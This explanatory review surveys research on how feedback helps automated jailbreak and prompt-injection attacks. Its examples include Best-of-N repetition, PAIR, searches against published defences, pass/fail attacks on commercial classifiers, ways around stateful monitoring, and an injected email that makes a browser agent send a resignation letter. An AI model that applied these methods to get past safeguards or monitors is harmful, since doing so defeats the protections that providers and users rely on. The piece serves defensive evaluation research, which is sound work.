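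Feedback did shape the attacks beforehand. The researchers tried various settings of each jailbreak on about 15 spare requests and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. Some of the jailbreaks also query a model repeatedly to improve a prompt. All this feedback was supposed to come from stand-in models rather than the targets, so the benchmark largely tests how well attacks transfer from one model to another. By mistake, one stand-in, a small Qwen model, was also among the eight targets, which may have made it look easier to attack than it is.

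The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five large ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than at baseline. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misclassified their replies. Whatever the cause, an attacker who could see the replies would have gone back to the plain request, so a negative gap doesn't measure how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

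Testing the same request with and without a jailbreak isolates the effect of the jailbreak, and fixed prompts make the test repeatable. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret because publishing them would help people misuse models and let developers train against the test. It chose open-weight models partly to control who kept copies of the prompts.

The scores are rough. On 859 replies that people had labelled, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe replies on the benchmark itself, because at that rate even a perfectly safe model would have about 37.9% of its replies reported as unsafe, and the reported averages are 11% and 19%. Perhaps more of the benchmark's replies were plain refusals, but we don't know how much lower the error rate was.

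Maple, Yucel and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise and grade each model relative to a reference model. If the judge was about equally accurate on two models, their grades can suggest which one better resisted this set of published jailbreaks. The grades don't measure what a determined attacker could achieve. The 18.65% is an average over eleven attacks, and an attacker can choose among them. Role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other kinds did so 12% to 15% of the time.

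### Fifteen rounds with the target's replies

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) contains 21 scenarios in which an attacker model can learn from its failures. In one, the target decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal meant to get a weak paper accepted. A program checks the target's decision. If the attack fails, the attacker sees its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the result of the check, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The target starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

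Across 945 contests, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
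| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost unbreakable. But the later rounds gave the attacker more tries as well as more feedback. If every try had the first round's 0.3% chance of success, fifteen independent tries would succeed at most 4.7% of the time, well short of 11.4%. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the first-round rate rests on only three successes. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, in which case fifteen tries would succeed up to 13% of the time with no feedback.

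The timing of the successes is better evidence. If the tries were independent and equally good, new successes should become rarer each round, because the easiest cases drop out first. Instead, there were three in the first round and 32 in the next two. So the later attacks were better than the first ones, either because the attacker had learned something or because it had started with a cautious probe, given that it had more rounds to come.

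Jain and colleagues also ran a control on three scenarios to separate the effect of history from that of extra attempts. Two attackers each got 15 attempts per contest, but only one could see its full history. That attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests (36%), and the other succeeded in none. The attacker without history failed about 540 times in a row, so its success rate per attempt is unlikely to be above 0.6%. Even at that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 8% of the time, so extra attempts can't explain the 36%.

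However, the control also hid the attacker's own earlier messages, so the attacker may have written nearly the same message fifteen times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a success rate over N tries means little unless the tries are genuinely different, and recommends counting the distinct replies that the tries produce. Jain and colleagues didn't include a cleaner control that showed the attacker its earlier messages but hid the target's replies and the results of the check.

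Results for PAIR, the jailbreak method that revises its prompt after each reply, allow a rough version of that comparison. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on 100 requests with three different sets of instructions for the attacker: role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. We can compare one opening prompt of each kind, written without feedback, with three successive prompts of a single kind, written with feedback. Both use three queries per request.

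| Three queries per request | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| One opening prompt of each kind, no feedback | 48% | 66% |
| Role-play, with feedback | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal, with feedback | 55% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority, with feedback | 69% | 75% |

On average, feedback beat variety by 11 points on Mistral and by less than one point on Qwen. Both are small models that are easy to jailbreak, so a varied set of first tries already does well. In the scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries*, first tries almost never work, and the history made a large difference. This fits the theory that feedback helps more when success is rare.

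The choice of attacker mattered too. With identical feedback, Opus won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. In the control experiment, Opus accounted for 11 of the 13 successes.

Much of what the attackers found was specific to one target. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful message sequences, which worked on the original target in 67% of trials and on the other two models in 12%. The exception was attacks found on GPT-5.4, which worked on Gemini 72% of the time. A benchmark of fixed prompts has to rely on attacks that still work on a different model, which probably makes a model look safer than it would against an attacker who could practise on it.

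Feedback was also more useful against a target with no memory of earlier rounds. In another test, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests against such a target and in 31% against one that retained the earlier rounds. An outsider can usually reset the target by opening a new chat, but a provider could remove some of this advantage by linking a customer's sessions.

### How far blind repetition can go

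*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) allowed far more than fifteen attempts. Its attacker made up to 10,000 per request, each with random changes such as scrambled letters and odd capitals. The attacker has to recognise a success so that it can stop, but it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

A single plain request got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. With altered requests, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. If every attempt on every request had a 0.6% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time, close to the actual 41%, but 10,000 attempts would almost always produce a success. The actual rate flattens out because some requests are much harder than others. Repeated attempts without feedback therefore succeed on the easy requests in few attempts and then make slow progress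 on the rest.

The random changes mattered a great deal. With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, altered requests succeeded 56% of the time, 22 times the rate for repeating the plain request. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results,

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a clean law, so a developer shouldn't extrapolate far beyond the attempts it has actually made.

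These targets are old, and the results don't carry over to the newer models in *Adaptive Adversaries*. But they show that a control with 15 attempts can't establish what an attacker could do with thousands of attempts and no feedback. At the time, making 100 attempts on each of the 159 requests cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half of them.

### Attacks built for each defence

Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences with new attacks built for each one. The original tests had mostly used fixed prompts or generic attacks with small budgets, and most had found attack success rates near zero. All the new automated attackers except the gradient method read the target's output after each attempt, and the table lists what else guided them. In the search attack results, defences that wrap around a separate model were tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON, which was tested with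 Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Attack | What else guided it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which emphasise the user's instructions | Search | A critic's comments and score | 99% and 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | Search | A critic's comments and score | 96% |
| MELON, which relies on a hidden test prompt | Search | A critic's comments and score; the defence's paper and code | 95% |
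| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, which are filters | Search | A critic's comments and score; the filter's verdict and confidence | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard, another filter | Search | The same as for the other filters | 71% |
| RPO, a protective system prompt | Reinforcement learning | Log-probabilities of a harmful reply; a classifier's score | 98% |
| RPO | Gradient | The loss and its gradients | 96% |
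| Circuit Breakers, a model trained to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | Log-probabilities of a harmful reply; a classifier's score | 100% |
| StruQ, which separates instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | Log-probabilities of a chosen phrase | 100% |
| Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Log-probabilities of the wanted answer and of the key | Bypassed every time |

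RPO was the only defence in the table attacked with gradients, and reinforcement learning worked slightly better against RPO than the gradient attack did. We can't use the table to rank the feedback signals, because Nasr and colleagues picked whichever attack they expected to work on each defence. It does show that an attacker can break most of these defences without gradients.

The target model often affected the success rate more than the defence did. With GPT-5 Mini as the target, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. These rates are well below the headline figure of 90%, though the researchers expect a larger budget to raise them.

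The successful searches were short, even though the paper assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Many outsiders could make that many queries if they had the same feedback.

The human contestants together beat the search, but their individual results were much closer to it. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios also used to test the search, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the search. The other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, with up to 800 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs.

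The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, and they learned from an automatic check whether they had succeeded. But they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

### The case for a well-informed attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to AI defences. Designs leak, companies publish them, and patient attackers can infer them, so a defence that depends on secrecy may fail suddenly. Secrecy did little to protect MELON, which the search usually beat without knowing its design.

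Kerckhoffs's principle is about knowledge of the design, though. Justifying a score after every attempt also requires assuming that somebody can run a copy of the defence. The principle allows a defence to keep a secret that is easy to change, so scoring attacks by their effect on Data Sentinel's key goes further than the principle requires. However, an attacker with a copy of the defence could do the same using their own key. Official testers sometimes get even more access.

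A good objection to this approach is that testing with a well-informed attacker shows whether someone can break a defence, but not how often people will. If the attacker breaks both, a defence that stops 99% of ordinary attempts gets the same result as one that stops half, even though their customers have very different experiences. Rando and colleagues describe a related view, that layers of imperfect safeguards might provide enough security if they make success unlikely. They ask researchers to state whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and to judge it accordingly.

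Some of the competition's results support the reply. On the one task used to test MELON, participants attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on succeeded in 11.1% of their submissions without the defence and 0.4% with it, so a defence that counts as broken may still have stopped most attempts. But on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with MELON, and in a PromptGuard test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attackers succeeded more often with the filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). Presumably this was because different or more practised people made the submissions, not because the filter helped them. These comparisons are too uncontrolled to predict how often a defence will fail in use.

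A fixed benchmark doesn't predict that either. MLCommons reports a frequency for its own mixture of attacks, but real attackers often use simpler tactics in different proportions.

### When two success rates are comparable

The headline figures from the three evaluations, about 19%, 11% and over 90%, do not show how much feedback helps attackers, because they measure different things. The first is the share of individual prompts that drew an unsafe reply, the second is the share of contests with at least one success in fifteen rounds, and the third is the success rate of a long search against a particular defence. The evaluations also used different targets, goals and checks.

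Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. One earlier paper failed the first condition when it compared the 89% success rate of a method called Generation Exploitation with GCG's 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

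Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times without any jailbreak, using a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of requests, at least one reply was harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a complicated method must clearly beat repetition to show that its feedback helps. They recommend repeated sampling as a standard baseline and Best-of-N as a stronger one.

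Judges can spoil a comparison even when the number of attempts is the same. For a single attempt, the expected measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Suppose two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures on one model, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

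An attack's settings can make as much difference as its feedback. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found that PAIR's best combination of instructions and rounds succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral-7B, while the average over all nine combinations was 39.7%. For bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a code and then makes the request in it, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to report the best and average success rates, along with the share of requests on which at least one setting worked, which was 100% for bijection learning. That share is based on 36 attempts per request, so, like any result from repeated tries, it should be compared with the same number of attempts at a single setting.

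## Tests of deployed safeguards that reveal only a block or a pass

Most of the attacks described so far ran on open models, or on defences that the researchers set up themselves. Commercial services often add classifiers, separate models that read each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. A provider can withhold log-probabilities, but it can't easily hide a block, since the customer doesn't get an answer. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt was blocked should struggle if nearly all of them are.

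### What the UK institute's attack cost

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attacker beat two companies' safeguards while seeing only whether each request was blocked. In both cases, the attacker found a universal jailbreak, which also worked on harmful questions not used in the search.

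| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained, so they aren't success rates. With basic re-prompting, the average against Anthropic's system rose to 68%. The institute used different questions for each company, so the table can't show whose safeguard was stronger.

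People had found Anthropic's system very hard to beat. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the attack, people spent about 3,700 hours red-teaming an earlier version. They held more than 300,000 chats, competed for up to $15,000, and found one universal jailbreak. The program sent roughly two queries for every chat they had held, each costing about a twentieth of a cent.

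The $330 covers only one run of the finished method. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic confirmed it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers. It also confirmed that this one would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written attacks. Both companies replicated the attack and developed countermeasures. They had at least six weeks' notice before publication, and the institute withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method.

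### How realistic the test was

The feedback was realistic, since any customer can see whether a request went through. But UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says the repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned.

That exemption could matter more than the price of the queries. If half of the 660,000 queries were blocked and the provider closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued for this reason that researchers should count flagged queries separately. They redesigned existing pass/fail attacks on classifiers to cause between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags, in some cases by sending many more queries overall. Even if a 7.3-fold reduction were possible here, the attacker would need about 450 accounts.

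The automated search also produced only the part of the attack aimed at the classifiers. A simple jailbreak that a person had found got past the underlying model's own refusals. An outsider would need such a jailbreak too, but the institute says these are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. The skill required is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's system is meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the test doesn't show that they could beat it.

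### Bans, charges and monitoring

Providers can make feedback harder to get without changing what it contains. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers, the company may temporarily cut off a user or a whole organisation whose suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI also warns that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger these checks.

Anthropic has started to charge for some blocks. In June 2026, customers paid nothing for requests that a classifier blocked before any output, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says Anthropic now bills such blocks in three categories, including biology, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Anthropic chose the categories with the fewest false alarms, and cybersecurity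 isn't one of them. The charge probably wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker, because 330,000 blocks at half a cent each would cost $1,650, which is little compared with the cost of months of research.

Attackers can evade bans by spreading queries over many accounts, so the institute recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a version that groups requests with similar meanings, whoever sent them. Once a group has five requests, a second model reads them together, and if it judges the group harmful, the system blocks every later request that falls into it. The attacker then gets the same answer to every attempt and can't use it to improve the next one.

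They tried to get 35 harmful requests past the filter with the institute's method and with a version of PAIR that received only pass-or-block results.

| | Each request judged alone | Similar requests also judged together | The same monitoring, with attacks adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's method: success rate | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR: success rate | 80% | 9% | 100% |
| Honest requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% | Not the aim of these attacks |

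Monitoring stopped the original attacks almost completely, but it blocked ten times as many honest requests and failed once the attackers adapted. One adapted attack used details of the defence that an outsider wouldn't know, but it still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the researchers gave it a different similarity model from the defender's. An attacker can also cause the monitoring to block other customers' honest requests. With just 250 queries, Sabolić and colleagues raised the share blocked by a further 5.2 percentage points.

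These results may overstate how often attacks would succeed against deployed services. The researchers built the defence from general-purpose models and gave it no account information, whereas a provider can also look at who is sending the requests. They also counted an attack as successful once the filter let it through, without checking whether a model would have given a harmful answer. Still, the success rates in the first column, 77% and 80%, show that pass/fail feedback gives little protection when the defence judges each request separately.

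### Hiding the reason for a block

A block can reveal more than one bit of information if it also shows what caused it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) found that attackers do better against layered safeguards when they can tell which layer blocked them. The paper advises developers to make all refusals look alike, and to run every layer even after one has flagged a request, so that response times don't reveal which layer flagged it.

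It is hard to say how much this would help. In the researchers' tests on safeguards they had built, the attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. A second attack, prepared on a stand-in system for attackers who couldn't tell, succeeded 33% of the time. But the first attack used 507 hours of computing on high-end chips and the second only 15. The researchers also tested the second attack against individual layers to choose which version to use, which an attacker who sees only a block or a pass couldn't do. Even 33% is high, since three earlier attacks never succeeded against the same safeguards.

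Anthropic, by contrast, discloses more than whether a request was blocked. *STACK* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request. With Fable 5, the API also gave the category of classifier responsible, such as biology or cybersecurity, which also distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Bricken and colleagues explain that customers can use the category to choose which model should take over.

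Honest users need such information because they are often the ones who get blocked. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer building ordinary business software complained that a warning hadn't identified the prompt or the rule at issue, so the developer didn't know what to avoid in future. If content doesn't appear, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to check the company's policies and, if the request is allowed, try a narrower one. Someone who doesn't know what went wrong may have to reword the request several times, which could look like an attack to a system that groups similar requests.

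### Sending false feedback

A provider can also lie to the attacker. The cookery chatbot could answer a suspicious request with something that looks like a coriander recipe but wouldn't work. If the attacker's judge accepts it, the search stops too early or continues from a failed attempt.

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) tested this on two small open models behind a filter, with 50 harmful requests for each. When the filter returned plain refusals, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests and GPTFuzz, another automated jailbreak method, on 20%. When it returned decoys instead, PAIR never succeeded and GPTFuzz succeeded on at most 2%. PAIR's judge accepted a decoy in 43 of 50 searches on one model and 47 of 50 on the other.

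They also calculated how many of the attacker's apparent successes would be real, assuming requests that would always get a harmful reply if there were no filter:

share that are real = βs / (βs + γ(1 − β))

Here β is the share of harmful replies that the filter misses, s is the share of real successes that the attacker's judge recognises, and γ is the share of decoys that it accepts as successes. Suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful replies. A lenient panel of judges recognised 97% of real successes and accepted 71% of decoys, so only 1.4% of apparent successes would be real. A stricter panel recognised 82% of real successes and accepted 8% of decoys, which would raise the share to 9.4%.

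The protection that decoys provide therefore depends on how many apparent successes the attacker can check properly. When 9.4% of them are real and the results are independent, checking five gives a 39% chance of finding a real success, and checking fifty gives 99%. Decoys make an attack more laborious but not impossible. They also don't work where the attacker can easily check the outcome, for example when a successful prompt injection sends the attacker an email.

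An attacker who expects decoys can do somewhat better. Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge about decoys and made the search repeat each apparent success. PAIR then succeeded on two of 50 requests, compared with five when the filter simply refused. That difference is too small to show that decoys work better than refusals against a prepared attacker.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested decoys on more models and attacks. In the best case, the decoys cut TAP's success rate from 94% to 0%. They were much less effective against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation. In one test, its success rate fell only from 97% to 78%. The paper's success rates come from the attack programs' own reports, which would normally count a convincing decoy as a success, so it isn't clear how the researchers excluded the decoys.

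### Who else the false feedback fools

Zhao and colleagues report that decoys didn't reduce the models' usefulness, but they measured this with a test of following ordinary instructions. Their system sends a decoy only when the model refuses, which would rarely happen on such a test. The risk is to people whose harmless requests the model wrongly refuses, because they might believe the decoy's false answer, whereas after a clear refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study the effect on honest users either, and they accept that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary.

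Users may object to safeguards that quietly weaken a model's answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that did this for requests about developing frontier AI. It was meant to avoid helping others build such systems, not to confuse automated attackers. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers objected strongly, the company apologised and agreed within about a day to make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

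Part of the objection was that hidden weakening could distort outside evaluations, according to WinBuzzer (2026), which also notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. A researcher measuring what a model can do might record a deliberately poor answer as the model's best. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and having a separate biology safeguard switch the conversation to a weaker model. The article could report the switch because it was visible, whereas a silent one would have made Fable 5 look bad at biology.

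Secrecy can also mislead the developer, because outsiders' failures are weak evidence that a safeguard is sound if they had too little feedback to run a good search. Davies and colleagues warn that weak attacks can give defenders false confidence, as they did with the image classifiers that had useless gradients. Anthropic's classifiers looked nearly unbreakable after thousands of hours of human effort, but a better search then beat them using feedback that had always been available to every customer.

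## Developers' own tests, where the attacker sees more than outsiders can

A developer can show its own automated attacker more than customers see, such as the target's private reasoning or a classifier's exact scores, and can let it practise on a model with no safeguards. OpenAI's attacker reads the target's reasoning, and Anthropic has given government testers both classifier scores and models without safeguards.

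### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, has a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the automated attacker the company built to find prompt injections against this agent.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on the attacker's own successes and failures. While still thinking, it can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and can repeat this process several times before choosing a final attack.

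An agent's reasoning can show why an attack failed when its actions don't. Suppose the agent reads a planted email and carries on with its task. It may have overlooked the instruction in the email, recognised it as a trick, or started to obey and lost track. The agent's actions look the same in all three cases, but the attacker would need to revise the attack differently for each.

OpenAI says the record gives the attacker richer feedback than a single pass/fail signal. Because the company hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, it also expects to have an "asymmetric advantage" in finding flaws first. It reports that the attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made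 the agent send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

The announcement gives no success rates, so we can't tell how much access to the target's reasoning helped the attacker. Rehearsing in the simulator would help even without that access. If one draft in twenty works and the simulator is accurate, an attacker that tries ten independent drafts has a 40% chance of finding one that works from pass/fail answers alone. Training may explain much of the attacker's remaining success, since RL-Hammer reached high success rates without access to its targets' reasoning.

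To separate these effects, OpenAI could give the same attacker the same number of simulations and vary only whether it sees the outcome, the agent's actions, or the agent's actions and reasoning. An outsider practising on their own account can already watch the actions, so the important comparison is between actions alone and actions with reasoning.

The claim about new strategies also depends on how thoroughly people had already searched, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of its human campaign. For an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, VentureBeat reports that 16 security researchers had 40 hours and found seven universal exploits. A program that runs continuously might well find something that a campaign of that size missed, whatever feedback it got.

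### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind chose to give its attackers less information than it could have. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that some attackers saw only Gemini's output, while others also saw probabilities. The researchers considered access to probabilities realistic because outsiders can sometimes approximate them, as Labunets and colleagues did through Google's fine-tuning service. The DeepMind researchers dropped the gradient method GCG after early trials because a search guided by probabilities found good attacks more efficiently.

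In each test, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry containing an injection meant to make Gemini send the attacker a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The same injection had to work across hundreds of conversations the attacker hadn't seen. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini made the right function call (a command to a tool) with the real detail in it.

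This strict check made it hard to score near misses. Gemini would sometimes send the email but write "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the passport number, and a judge model had trouble ranking such failures. The researchers' version of TAP therefore used edit distance, which measures how much of Gemini's output would have to change to match the function call the attacker wanted.

They first attacked Gemini 2.0 with no added defences, which cost less than $10 per successful attack. They then used successful attacks from these programs as examples to generate thousands of injections, trained Gemini 2.5 on them, and ran new attacks against it. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the results for passport numbers.

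| Attack | What guided it | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | The output's edit distance from the wanted function call | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | The probability of success; a critic's suggestions | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | The probability of success | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

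Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but TAP, which received the least feedback, still nearly always succeeded in the calendar test. If Google had used only Beam Search, it would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was safe in that test. The difference in feedback probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because TAP writes readable text, while Beam Search adds random tokens that the model may have learned to ignore. Still, the extra information Beam Search got from the probabilities didn't make up for its weaker way of proposing attacks.

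Replaying old attacks would have been even more misleading. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. On that model 92% succeeded, but on Gemini 2.5 only 18% did. The researchers acknowledge that, without new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

Adapting to the target didn't always help, though. They also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack that adapted to the defence did at least as well as one prepared on the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defence made the score too noisy to guide the search, just as spoiled gradients had failed to guide attacks on image classifiers. A developer should therefore run both kinds of attack and count whichever does better.

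### What government testers received

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave unusual access to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The table combines the lists in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

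| What testers received | Company | What an ordinary user has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | A block or an answer |
| The reasoning of models that monitor for misuse | OpenAI | A block or an answer |
| Models with some or all safeguards removed | Both | The protected model |
| Details of how the safeguards work and what they should block | Both | Public policies and descriptions |
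| Testing without account bans | OpenAI | An account that the company can close |

The testers found serious flaws at both companies. Some inputs got past Anthropic's early classifiers with a false note that a person had reviewed them, a flaw Anthropic then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response instead of blocking only that attack. The testers later used an automated system to turn a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one.

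The UK institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports at OpenAI. Some described ways harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its classifiers.

CAISI's most striking result at OpenAI may have depended more on skill than on privileged feedback. CAISI had used early access to learn about the system's architecture, but it attacked the released product. Its team found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

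The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped, and Anthropic says the live scores helped testers refine their attacks. Nobody reports a comparison with an equally skilled team without this access, so we don't know how much it helped.

Indirect evidence supports letting testers start with an unprotected model and then work through increasingly strong safeguards, as Anthropic did. Yin and colleagues' attacker needed a similar sequence because it learned nothing when it started on the hardest target.

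### What Anthropic's system cards report

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that its developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the conditions for its adaptive prompt injection tests "a deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker can practise on the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment they target, and that repeated attempts raise their risk of detection.

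For coding and computer-use tasks, Anthropic used Shade, an attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people, and it made 200 attempts per scenario. For browser tasks, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives results with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same two figures with extra safeguards |
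|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

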